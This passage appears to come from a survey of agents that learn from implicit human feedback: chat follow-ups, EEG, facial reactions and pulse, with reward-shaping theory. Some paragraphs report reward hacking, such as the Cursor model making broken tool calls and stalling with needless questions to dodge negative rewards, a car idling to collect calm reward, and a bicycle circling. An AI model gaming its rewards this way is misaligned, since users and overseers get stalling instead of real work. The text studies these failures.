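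Tangrams make this difficult because one figure might look like a bat, a lowercase w or a spaceship. The model, IDEFICS2-8B, handles text and images. After initial training on 25 games between people, it won 31.4 percent of its games.

The model improved in rounds of about 330 games. After each round, an unmodified copy of IDEFICS2-8B reread the dialogues and judged whether each reply was positive or negative feedback on the move before it. The prompt listed words such as "no" and "undo" as negative signs, and simply moving on as a possible positive one. The copy was instructed to lean towards negative if a reply sounded neutral. It received only the text, without the pictures or the correct answers.

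A model can understand a reply such as "no that is a bird, try again" even if it can't tell a bird from a rabbit in a tangram, so it can recognise its failures at a task it is still bad at. The final move of each game has no reply, so the method left it out of training, even if that move won the game.

The researchers compared three ways to train on these judgements. The first copies approved moves and discards the rest. The second also penalises rejected moves, but with a tenth of the weight and a brake like the one in CerealBar. The third, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), trains on outputs labelled desirable or undesirable. They also tried letting the judge answer "neutral". The table shows the percentage of games won after three rounds.

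| Training method | Two possible judgements | Three possible judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Copy approved moves only | 78.7 | 74.0 |
| Reward approved moves, penalise rejected ones | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| KTO | 46.9 | 66.1 |

The simplest method worked best, so the researchers continued it for three more rounds. Its success rate stalled at about 77 percent, then rose to 81.9 percent. When they retested the first model at the end, it won 33.0 percent of its games, so practice by the human players explains little of the gain. Pairs of people won all of their roughly 50 games. The experiment involved 7,230 games and cost $11,180.

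The model's individual moves improved less than its success rate. The share that exactly matched what a human annotator would have done rose from 31 percent at the start to 52 percent by the end. The model could win with so many imperfect moves because its partner had several turns to correct them.

In the picture game, learning from rejected moves may have failed because a rejection gives so little information. A move can change any combination of the ten pictures, so ruling out one of the 1,023 possible changes leaves 1,022. Suhr and Artzi's program had only five actions to choose from, and negative feedback did help it. By the fourth round of a comparison, the full version had 81.0 percent accuracy, and a version trained without negative feedback had 76.8 percent. But the number of options can't be the whole explanation, since Kojima and colleagues' instruction writer had vastly more possible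 sentences to choose from and still did slightly better with negative examples. The negative labels in the picture game were also less reliable than the positive ones.

### How often the judge was right

To check the judge, human annotators read the replies to a sample of moves and decided whether the speaker was satisfied. They agreed with one another 93 percent of the time, so the replies were usually clear. They rated the speaker as satisfied or neutral for more than 90 percent of the moves the judge approved. The judge's typical error was to reject a move that had satisfied the speaker, for example when she moved on to the next target without comment. These errors made up about 15 percent of all its judgements.

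Suppose the speaker is satisfied with 40 of 100 moves, and the judge wrongly rejects 15 of these and wrongly approves two others. The judge then approves 27 moves, 25 of them (93 percent) correctly, and rejects 73, 58 of them (79 percent) correctly. A method that copies only approved moves loses 15 good examples but learns only two mistakes. A method that also penalises rejected moves discourages those 15 good moves.

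A speaker can also be satisfied when the model has misunderstood her description. The model might happen to select a different target, which still helps them win, so she has no reason to object. The model then learns to connect her description with the wrong picture.

### Thanks for trying

A few misread replies can ruin a model in a less forgiving setting. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that did tasks for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge accepted. In an online shop, the score of a model trained with perfect judgements rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week.

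Kongsilp then used a separate judge that read only the shopper's request and reaction. Some shoppers thanked the model warmly for trying and left without buying anything, and the judge counted this as success. Three of five models each learned from one to three of these failures. After the first night, their scores fell to between 0 and 3 points, and they had practically stopped buying anything.

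A later judge first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. In Kongsilp's test of both judges on recorded reactions, it misread 1.0 percent of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 15.8 percent for the earlier judge. Four of the five models trained with it stayed fairly close to models trained with perfect judgments for two weeks. But the judge accepted so few attempts that the models had only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. The cause of the decline is unknown, as the lessons were still mostly correct.

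Reading reactions correctly doesn't help if the user is mistaken. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database the model was supposed to change. They often sincerely thanked the model for changes it had not made or had got wrong, and 80 percent of the lessons the judge accepted were failures. The larger of two models' completion rate on its test tasks fell from 23 percent to 4 percent. Even with perfect judgements it fell to 13 percent, so bad lessons explain only part of the decline.

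MultiRef's design avoids most of these problems. The speaker knows the targets and sees wrong selections marked in red. She earns a bonus for winning and can't win until the model corrects its mistakes, so thanking it and moving on would lose her the bonus. Each reply also comes directly after one move, which makes credit assignment easy. In CerealBar, followers likewise earn points by doing what the leader intended.

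### Follow-up messages in ordinary chat

Moving on suggests approval in MultiRef, but it may mean nothing in a chatbot conversation, where people have no shared score or list of targets and can leave whenever they like. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages, and about 86 percent of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

Praise can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that users rarely praised a chatbot and sometimes did so when it complied with a harmful request. A language model that sorted users' replies into positive, negative and no feedback was right only 55 percent of the time across full conversations. Training on answers rewritten in response to complaints helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

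*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) may report the largest improvement from training on users' follow-ups in real conversations. In a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, about 27 percent of user messages repeated or refined an earlier request in a way that contained feedback, and only about 1 percent were praise. The researchers had an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, revise its answers in line with such feedback, then trained it to prefer the revisions. An AI judge preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5 percent of the time before training and 52.0 percent after. Ten human participants preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 72.6 percent of comparisons.

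Much of this gain did not depend on what users had written, since a version that rewrote the answers without seeing the follow-ups reached 46.3 percent. The gain also depended on filtering. Training on all the revisions, without a separate reward model to remove bad ones, improved the result by only 2.5 points. The users had been replying to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced its answers with Llama's before revising them, so some complaints may have been about faults the new answers didn't have.

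Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate judge. Their method gives the model the user's next message and measures how this changes the probability of each word in the earlier answer. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The training signal for a word is

A = log [P(word | conversation, next message) / P(word | conversation)],

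where both probabilities also take into account the words before it in the answer. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.6 to 0.06, its signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. "Yes" itself may become more likely. The signal can therefore identify the faulty part of an answer, which a single label for a whole move or instruction cannot. When the next message was about something else, the signals were close to zero.

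Training on 14,000 logged conversations raised a small model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models respond to instructions, from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but made it slightly worse at maths and coding. A larger model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 percent. These conversations came from a collection selected for containing feedback, and the larger model reached 50.7 percent when trained on randomly chosen conversations instead.

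Some deployed systems now learn from their users. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a personal agent that trains on its user's corrections and repeated requests as she works. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the makers of the coding tool Cursor turn users' responses into rewards for its model. According to a summary on daily.dev, they release a new version every five hours, and the training reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13 percent. The model also learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits that users might object to.

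## Learning a task from signals whose meaning is unknown

The language model in the picture game could learn from "no that is a bird" because it could already interpret "no". Other agents had similar help: Robotaxi's decoder trained on reactions to known gains and losses, and the EEG decoder for Catch trained on moves that a program could mark as right or wrong. Without such help, an agent can't learn the task until it can interpret the signals, and interpreting them depends on having learned the task. Some researchers have tried to solve both problems together.

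### Twenty-five possible goals

In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014; BCI stands for brain–computer interface), Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues had people watch an agent move around a five-by-five grid. Each person knew which square was the goal and deliberately but silently judged every move while electrodes recorded their EEG. A decoder for error-related potentials normally needs 300 to 600 labelled examples from each person. This agent had none, but it was given the 25 possible goal squares and a way to reach each of them.

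For each possible goal, the agent determines which of its past moves would have been correct. This divides the recorded signals into two groups, "correct" and "wrong". Each group should contain similar signals if the goal is the true one, but the groups will be mixed if it isn't.

Suppose the grid is a row of squares numbered 1 to 5, and the person wants square 4. For simplicity, each brain response is one made-up number, and the agent doesn't know whether high numbers are good or bad.

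| Move | Signal | If the goal is 1 or 2 | If the goal is 3 | If the goal is 4 | If the goal is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 4 | 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| 4 → 5 | 8 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| 5 → 4 | 3 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 4 → 3 | 7 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 → 2 | 9 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 → 3 | 1 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct |
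| Average of "correct" signals | | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Average of "wrong" signals | | 3.7 | 6.3 | 8 | 6.3 |

Only square 4 separates all the low numbers from the high ones, so the agent has found the goal and learned that a low number means approval.

To measure how cleanly the groups separate, Grizou and colleagues fit a bell curve to each and calculate how much the curves overlap. For a signal with one number, the overlap is exp(−D), where

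D = (m₁ − m₂)² / (4(v₁ + v₂)) + ½ ln[(v₁ + v₂) / (2√(v₁v₂))].

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two groups, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. The overlap is about 0.01 for square 4 and 0.92 for every other square. After each move, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by 1 minus its overlap. If the overlaps stayed the same, each move would multiply the ratio of square 4's weight to any other square's weight by about 12. The agent settles on a goal when that goal's share of the total weight reaches 0.99. This share isn't a true probability, because the agent counts the early signals again after every move.

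Squares 1 and 2 have identical labels in the table, and only a step from one to the other would distinguish them. The agent therefore plans its route to reach places where the possible goals imply different labels for the same move. In simulations with recorded EEG, an agent that always headed for the most probable goal never identified the correct goal within 400 moves.

Grizou and colleagues tested their agent with four people, who each took part in five runs with a new random goal each time. The agent identified the correct goal in all 20 runs, after an average of 85 moves (range 47 to 157). At one move every three seconds, 85 moves take a little over four minutes. Four people is a small sample, but guessing among 25 squares would almost never succeed 20 times in a row.

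Once the agent knows one goal, it can label all the signals it has collected, train an ordinary decoder on them, and find later goals faster. The researchers tested this with recordings from ten other people. When the signals were clear, the agent found about 20 goals in 400 moves, while calibration alone would have used roughly 400 examples. It found fewer goals when the signals were less distinct.

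The method can fail when two goals are mirror images. If the person wants square 5, every move towards it is correct, but the same move would be wrong if the goal were square 1. Both goals divide the signals into the same two groups, with the labels "correct" and "wrong" swapped, so they fit the signals equally well. One remedy is to give the agent an extra action, declaring "I have arrived", which is correct only at the goal. Declaring this in square 3 is wrong for both goals. If the signal that follows resembles the signals after moves towards square 1, those moves were also wrong, and the goal must be square 5.

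A companion paper, *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), states the underlying assumption that the person and the machine agree in advance on the possible tasks and signal meanings. The possible tasks are easy to list when they are 25 squares, but not when they are all the things someone might want from a household robot.

### Learning without a list of goals

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for such a list. In each round, the agent sees a situation x, takes an action a and receives feedback y, which could be a gesture, a sound or a brain signal. A hidden reward r is 1 if the action was good and 0 if it was bad. As in the dog-training game, an action does not affect which situation comes next.

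The researchers' main assumption is that the feedback depends on the situation and action only through the hidden reward. A user might clap after every good action and sigh after every bad one, or do the reverse, but she can't sigh one way for spilled coffee and another way for a broken plate. The feedback may be noisy, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the situation or action.

The agent learns a policy and a decoder at the same time. The decoder gives each piece of feedback a score from 0 to 1, and the agent looks for the pair that maximises how much higher the policy's average score is than that of random actions. Under the assumption, this difference equals

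(V − V₀) × D,

where V is the policy's true success rate, V₀ is the success rate of random actions, and D is now the decoder's average score after good actions minus its average score after bad ones. Because the feedback depends only on the reward, D is the same for every policy. A decoder that makes mistakes shrinks all the differences by the same factor, so the best policy still comes out on top.

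An agent that mistakes sighs for applause can also earn a high score by always doing the wrong thing, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The table compares a perfect decoder with one that exactly reverses good and bad, assuming that each situation has exactly one right choice.

| Number of choices | Best policy, correct decoder | Worst policy, reversed decoder |
|---|---|---|
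| Ten | (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 | (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 |
| Two | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 |

The correct interpretation is easy to identify when there are ten choices, because random actions are usually wrong and the agent can improve on them a great deal. With two choices, the interpretations tie, so the researchers also assume that random actions fail more often than they succeed, by a wide enough margin to allow for an imperfect decoder.

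The agent cannot avoid making some assumption of this kind. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) show in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* that every such task has a counterpart in which good and bad are swapped but the agent observes exactly the same things. The two spectators who grimace at every catch, one excited and one annoyed, are an example. More data cannot tell them apart, but a single trustworthy label could, because once the agent has sorted the feedback into two groups, it only needs to know which group is good.

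### What the theorem guarantees

If the assumptions hold and the agent has collected enough random actions, its policy will, with high probability, be nearly as good as the best one it could have learned. The possible shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. The shortfall is larger when the feedback reveals less about the reward. Before the agent has enough data, there is no guarantee that it will even improve in the right direction.

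The 2021 experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The agent saw a digit and guessed which it was. It then received a picture of a 1 if the guess was right, or a 0 if it was wrong, but nobody told it what these pictures meant. After 60,000 random guesses, it learned to identify 82.2 percent of digits correctly, compared with 85.6 percent for an agent told directly whether each guess was right. Each result varied by more than four points between runs, so not being told what the feedback meant made little difference to accuracy.

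Even here, training often moved towards the reversed solution. The researchers added a check based on the same assumption about random actions. If the decoder scored more than half of the random guesses as good, the program reversed the decoder.

Sorting the feedback pictures into 0s and 1s would also have solved this task, but sorting doesn't work in general. The researchers describe a version in which one digit means "right", the other nine mean "wrong", and all ten appear equally often when the agent guesses at random. Sorting then produces ten equal groups, with no sign of which one means "right". Interaction-grounded learning can find that digit because some policy makes it appear every time.

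This experiment used no human reactions. To supply 60,000 of them at the pace of Xu and colleagues' grid games, a spectator would have to watch random behaviour for 25 hours. Grizou and colleagues' agent needed only minutes because it had a short list of goals and could already reach each one.

### Feedback that varies with the action or the person

The assumption fails if the feedback contains information about the action itself. In the 2022 paper's example, a person imagines a number while a program tries to guess it from a brain scan. When the program displays its guess, her brain activity reflects both the number she sees and whether it is correct.

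Xie and colleagues solve this by learning a separate decoder for each action. The user sees the same thing in every round where the program displays a 7, so any remaining connection between the imagined number and the feedback in those rounds must come from the reward. The agent looks for a decoder whose scores it can predict from the situation. It then has to determine which scores are good for each action separately, for example by assuming that a 7 is usually wrong when it guesses at random.

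They tested this with software that simulates brain scans using real human data. With three possible numbers, the original method stayed at chance, about 33 percent, while the new one reached 89 percent with the least noise and 64 percent with the most. In another test, on 271 classification datasets where the feedback included the action, the original method averaged 16 percent accuracy, worse than the 25 percent from always giving the same answer. The new method averaged 36 percent, far below the 58 percent of an agent that saw the true reward. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) instead kept the original assumption and designed a decoder that enforces it, which outperformed the earlier method.

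People also express the same opinion in different ways. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) allows for this in recommendation systems. The method assumes that each person reacts the same way to everything she likes, but that another person may react differently. It tries to infer which item a person was shown from her reaction.

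Suppose a site picks one of ten articles at random, and a reader likes one of them and ignores the other nine. If she reacts with pleasure, the probability that she saw the article she likes rises from 10 to 100 percent. If she shows no interest, the probability that she saw any given one of the other nine rises only to 11 percent. The method treats a reaction as meaningful if it more than doubles the probability of the item shown.

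An article she hates would produce just as large a jump. On data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users, a version of the method that recognised only "good" and "not good" increased dislikes by about 34 percent over the existing system. The researchers then added a third state for indifference and told the agent that some feedback, such as an angry emoji, is definitely negative. This version no longer sought out dislikes, but only because the researchers had supplied part of the meaning. It performed about as well as the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had designed by hand.

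In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proved the first performance guarantee for feedback that differs between people or situations. They require that, on average, fewer than half of the actions succeed in any situation and that at least one is clearly good. In their digit experiment, the feedback was a picture of the next digit up after a correct guess and the next digit down after a wrong one, so a 4 meant "right" after a 3 but "wrong" after a 5. The better of their two algorithms reached 90 percent accuracy on new pictures.

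All of this work dealt with single decisions, but most games require a series of moves. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to agents that take several steps and receive feedback only at the end. The average shortfall per game still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly. Halving it takes about 16 times as many games, compared with about eight times as many rounds for single decisions.

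This version also assumes that the hidden reward depends only on the final situation and action, and that the rules of the game are the same for everyone. If the agent reaches a dead end where every action is equally good or bad, it can't learn from the feedback how bad the dead end is, so the designer has to supply its value. In a simulated three-step task where the feedback was reversed in 30 percent of games, the agent's average reward approached 0.7, close to the maximum of 0.729. In a two-turn booking task based on real dialogues, with wrong options written by a language model, the average reward reached 0.95 out of 1.

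### Drama and importance

Real reactions don't fit these assumptions well. People watching Robotaxi may laugh at a spectacular crash but show no reaction when the bus clips a roadblock. Both events are bad, so the viewers' reactions depend on something other than the reward.

This can do more than slow the agent down. Suppose an agent can choose directly among a passenger, a roadblock and a parked car, and the only feedback is whether the observer visibly reacts. The reaction rates below are invented. The last two columns show how many points better or worse each choice would look than choosing at random, which produces a reaction 42 percent of the time.

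| The agent always chooses | Observer reacts | If a reaction means "good" | If no reaction means "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger | 30% | −12 | +12 |
| The roadblock | 5% | −37 | +37 |
| The parked car | 90% | +48 | −48 |

The original method would select the largest number in the table, interpret reactions as approval, and produce a policy that drives into parked cars. The assumption that settles the swap holds here, because random choices are bad two times out of three, so the failure comes from the other assumption. The method has no information about what pleasure looks like. It finds the reaction that a policy can make much more common than random behaviour does, so if people react most to dramatic events, the policy will cause them.

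The extensions don't solve this, because one lets reactions depend on the action and another lets them depend on the situation, but what the bus hits depends on both. Maghakian and colleagues say the problem is intractable if feedback can vary freely with both. They also acknowledge that real users react differently to different content, and cite a study in which people clicked on news articles they strongly disliked 15 percent of the time.

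Grizou and colleagues' method also assumes that a response depends only on whether a move was correct. If the electrodes had mainly picked up eye movements to the left or right, the signals would have separated most cleanly into leftward and rightward moves, and the agent would always have inferred a goal at the edge of the grid. The agent found all the randomly chosen goals, so eye movements were probably not a serious problem in that experiment.

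Reactions also change over time. Interaction-grounded learning starts with random actions, so a decoder that fits reactions from this period may not fit later ones, when the agent rarely errs and its mistakes are more surprising. The 2021 paper acknowledges that successive EEG measurements are related, which violates its main assumption. Xie and colleagues suggest first using statistical methods to remove the influence of the situation and action from the signal, but this would be hard to do without also removing some of the reaction, because whether an action is good depends on both.

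## How the signals compare

The eight cases differ in what the researchers measured, where the correct answers came from and whether the result trained an agent.

| Case | Signal | Did researchers ask for reactions? | Source of labels | Delay | Decoding quality | Did an agent learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite Mario | Face | From about half the trainers | Trainers' key presses | Clips cover 1 second either side of a press | 66–78% accuracy, new people | Yes, from recordings |
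| Robotaxi | Face and head | No | Known rewards, tied to pay | From 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 after | Led to the best behaviour in 7 of 10 sessions, new people | Yes, live |
| Wobble, Catch and Maze | EEG | No | Program that knew the right moves | About 0.3 seconds | Area under the curve 0.77–0.89, known people | Yes, apparently from recordings |
| Flappy Bird, Lunar Lander and robot arm | Blood flow | Watchers had to judge, not react | Failures that researchers built in | 5–7 seconds | F1 0.66 for known people, 0.49 for new ones (two levels) | Robot arm only, from recordings |
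| Space Invaders | Face, head and eyes | No | Partner the player preferred | Not measured | F1 0.56 with a survey, 0.50 for the survey alone | No |
| Dog training | Silence | Trainers had to teach | None; habits inferred from explicit feedback | Within a 2-second turn | No separate figure | Yes, live |
| CerealBar and MultiRef | Next move or reply | Only CerealBar, with two questions | Planned path, or a language model's reading | One turn | Over 90% of approvals sound in MultiRef | Yes, between rounds of live games |
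| Five-by-five grid | EEG of unknown meaning | People had to judge each move | None; a list of 25 goals | Within a 3-second turn | Right goal in 20 of 20 runs | It learned the goal, live |

The figures for decoding quality can't be ranked against one another. Suppose an agent makes 20 wrong moves in 100, and a decoder flags 80 percent of the wrong moves and 20 percent of the right ones. Its accuracy is 80 percent, the same as that of a decoder that never flags anything. The F1 score for wrong moves is 0.62 for the first decoder and 0 for the second. However, F1 also depends on how well the agent plays. If half the moves were wrong, the first decoder would score 0.80 with the same flagging rates. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on how common mistakes are, but it summarises performance across all thresholds, and an agent has to use a single one.

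### What accuracy buys

Give a right move the value v = 1 and a wrong move the value v = −1. If each label is correct with probability p, whatever the situation, the average label for a move is

pv + (1 − p)(−v) = (2p − 1)v.

When some labels are wrong, right moves still score higher on average than wrong ones, but by a smaller margin. Noise in the average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so an agent needs four times as many labels to detect a difference half as large. The number of labels it needs therefore grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a label is correct.

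| p | 2p − 1 | 1/(2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.66 | 0.32 | 9.8 |
| 0.73 | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| 0.78 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.6 |

The figures 0.66, 0.73 and 0.78 are accuracies from Li and colleagues' Mario study. By this rule, an agent needs about three times as many labels from the least accurate condition as from the most accurate one. For a single move, a majority vote needs 25 labels to be right 95 percent of the time if p is 0.66, but only 7 if p is 0.78. Raising p from 0.73 to 0.78 reduces the number of labels needed by only about a third, so accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the agents in those two conditions.

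When a decoder recognises right and wrong moves at different rates, p is the average of the two. In Xu and colleagues' Maze results for 12 people, EEG decoding identified an average of 73 percent of wrong moves and 70 percent of right ones, which gives a factor of 5.4. Online workers who labelled moves by hand at the same pace identified 53.4 percent of wrong moves and 74.1 percent of right ones, for a factor of 13.2. An agent would then need about 2.4 times as many labels from the workers as from EEG. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the workers' errors were presumably missed key presses, which an agent could ignore.

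### Errors that more data does not remove

The rule assumes the decoder is equally reliable everywhere. Suppose a maze has ten junctions and the decoder is right 82 percent of the time at nine of them. At the tenth, where the correct path first leads away from the goal, it recognises the correct move only 40 percent of the time and the wrong move 50 percent. The decoder's overall accuracy is still 78 percent.

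At the tenth junction, however, the average label is −0.2 for the correct move and 0 for the wrong one. With ten labels for each move, the agent might still choose correctly by luck, but with 1,000 it almost certainly won't. If every route to the goal passes through that junction, an agent that chooses wrongly there will never reach the goal, even if it has learned the other nine perfectly.

Xu and colleagues found signs of such differences in Maze. Their decoder detected 77 percent of wrong moves into a new square and 72 percent of errors in which the agent stayed where it was. Nine of the ten most easily detected errors were moves into a new square. For wrong moves, accuracy also varied much more between situations than between people, although having few recordings of each situation could explain some of that variation. A five-point difference would not reverse the agent's preferences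 by itself, but it means the decoder's errors depend on the situation. Adding more spectators would not help if the same moves confuse all of them.

### Where the signal enters

The two live experiments with bodily signals, Robotaxi and the five-by-five grid, gave the agent a short list of possible answers, so a few minutes of reactions were enough. This approach fails if the list leaves out what the person wants.

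Adding the decoded signal to the reward requires no such list. It also lets a reaction to one move affect earlier moves, through the return. But the agent has to gather enough labels in each kind of situation, and if the decoder consistently misreads reactions, those errors become part of what the agent tries to maximise. Changing the Q-value target has the same risk.

Replay priority is safer but weaker. It changes how often the agent practises a recorded step but not the step's reward, so a misreading mostly wastes practice. In Santaniello and colleagues' robot arm experiment, changing the priority helped less than changing the Q-value target. The priority results were nearly the same whether the decoder used two levels, three levels or a continuous error. Santaniello and colleagues suggest that a priority may only need to separate good steps from bad ones.

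In Xu and colleagues' second method, training was slower and less stable if the weight on the extra reward did not decline over time. The weight starts at 3 and halves about every 55 games. The method also did better than a neural network that simply extended the decoder's labels to new situations. That comparison used two people, whose decoders were right 71 and 78 percent of the time.

### Which added rewards are safe

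An extra reward can speed up learning and still make the wrong policy best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extra rewards avoid this. Let Φ(s) be any number attached to a state s, called its potential. If the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

then every policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it, and vice versa. For an extra reward of any other form, there is some task in which it changes the best policy.

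Suppose a game has two states, Far and Near. From Far the agent can only move to Near. From Near it can finish, which earns 1 and ends the game, or go back to Far. All other moves earn 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A designer who wants to speed up learning might add a reward of 0.5 for each move from Far to Near. Or she could set the potential Φ to 0.5 for Near and 0 for Far and for the end of the game. Moving to Near then adds 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and leaving Near in either direction subtracts 0.5.

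| Policy, starting from Near | Written reward only | With a bonus of 0.5 | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 2.37 | −0.5 |

With the simple bonus, the agent gets the highest return by never finishing. With the potential, both returns fall by 0.5, so finishing still gives the higher return. They fall equally because the potentials cancel along any path. The agent gains γΦ when it enters a state and loses Φ when it leaves on the next turn, and discounting reduces that loss to γΦ. This leaves only −Φ for the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

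Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a simulated bicycle that had this problem. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Klassen adds that a good potential estimates how much return the agent can still expect from each state. A person's impression of how well the game is going could serve as such an estimate. A wrong impression might slow learning, but it could not change which policy is best.

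Most of the signals in the table don't have this form. A penalty for each ErrP depends on the move, not just on the states before and after it, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Xu and colleagues' second method is partly protected. Their choice of baseline for each state is harmless because it changes the extra reward only by a difference of potentials. The rest of the extra reward is safe if it favours the best move in every state, because a policy that is best for each of two rewards is also best for their sum. If the decoder has made it favour a worse move, only the shrinking weight limits the damage.

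### Delay

An agent can subtract a constant delay, but a variable one is harder to handle, and how much it matters depends on the pace of the game. Facial reactions in Robotaxi began anywhere within a 6.4-second range, which covers about four moves in a game with one move every 1.5 seconds.

Suppose a decoder classifies reactions correctly 78 percent of the time but can't identify which of four recent moves caused each one. If it picks a move at random, and the wrong picks average out to zero, the useful part of each label shrinks from 0.56 to 0.14. Training then takes 51 times as many labels as it would with perfect ones, up from 3.2 times. The Robotaxi agent avoided most of this loss by learning only from moments when the bus hit something.

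ErrPs have a shorter and more regular delay, but they still limit how fast the agent can move. Xu and colleagues' decoder examined 0.8 seconds of EEG after each move, so the responses would overlap at two moves per second. Key presses have a similar limit. The online workers took about half a second to mark a wrong move. They caught wrong moves about as often when the agent moved every second as every 1.5 seconds, but caught only 22 percent when it moved every half second.

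The blood-flow signal is too slow for judging single moves in any of these games, and a player's preference between two whole games takes even longer to obtain.

### New people and new games

No test of the Mario or Robotaxi decoder combined new people with a new task.

Xu and colleagues tested transfer between several pairs of games. On Maze, the decoder trained on Catch had an area under the curve of 0.81, while one trained on the simpler game Wobble scored 0.69. A decoder trained on Maze scored 0.79 on Catch and 0.68 on Wobble. Transfer therefore depends on the games, and Wobble seems to be a poor match for the other two. Each score is an average over five people, and the same people took part in both games.

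Blood flow transferred worst to new people. Even after training on 30 percent of a new person's data, Santaniello and colleagues' models explained only 23 percent of the variation in the continuous error in the best condition, playing Lunar Lander.

Words and silence transfer more easily. The language model that judged replies in MultiRef needed no training on the game or its players, and the dog-training program estimated each trainer's habits as it went.

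### Predicting reactions from the scene

If a person has to react to everything an agent does, the agent can practise only as fast as she can react. Some researchers have instead recorded people's reactions once and trained a network to predict them from what the people saw. The agent then learns from the predictions without anyone having to watch. Christiano and colleagues similarly trained a network to predict people's choices between clips.

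In *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018), four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When a person is anxious, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse in the finger weakens, and this can begin before a collision. A network learned to predict the strength of the pulse from the driver's view, on a scale from 0 to 1. On later parts of the same recordings, its typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19.

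A new agent then learned to drive with the reward

λR + (1 − λ)C,

where R is a written reward, C is the predicted pulse strength (higher when a driver would be calmer) and λ sets the balance. In separate tasks, R rewarded speed, distance from the start or reaching a goal, and every task had a penalty for crashing. Over ten runs per setting, a λ of about 0.25 worked best, and the agent learned faster than it did from either reward alone.

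When λ was low, the car stayed safe by hardly moving, which is the kind of failure the theorem describes. The predicted calm was a reward on every step, so the car could keep collecting it by staying in a quiet spot. McDuff and Kapoor could have used the prediction as a potential instead, rewarding only changes in calm, which would have left the best policy unchanged. They did try gradually reducing the weight on calm during training, so that the car learned early on not to crash and the written reward counted for more later.

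One test replaced C with 1 − exp(−distance) to check whether the network had learned more than the distance to the nearest wall. The agent did worse, which suggests that the pulse carried extra information, perhaps about tight turns at speed. But this formula flattens out quickly. If the distance was in metres, the reward was already at 95 percent of its maximum three metres from a wall, so a better formula might have worked as well as the pulse.

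*Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor, 2019) used smiles to encourage a car to explore. Five people each drove around a maze for about 11 minutes with no goal except exploring, and a network learned to predict from each view how likely the driver was to smile. The car already had a policy, copied from a human driver, that scored five steering angles. The researchers added six times the predicted probability of a smile to each score, and the car took the angle with the highest total. They did not use the predictions as a reward for reinforcement learning.

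| Steering method | Average drive before a collision | Area covered per drive | Collisions in 2,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy | 53 seconds | 727 m² | 38 |
| Copied policy and predicted pulse | 88 seconds | 953 m² | 23 |
| Copied policy and predicted smile | 80 seconds | 1,059 m² | 27 |

The car covered the most ground per drive when guided by predicted smiles and had the fewest collisions when guided by predicted pulse. The smile-guided car covered slightly less ground per second than the copied policy, but more per drive because it stayed on the road longer. Zadok and colleagues chose the weight of six by trying several values in the same kind of test, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Their method can work even if a smile doesn't mean approval, as long as people smile more in places that are good to drive towards, such as open road.

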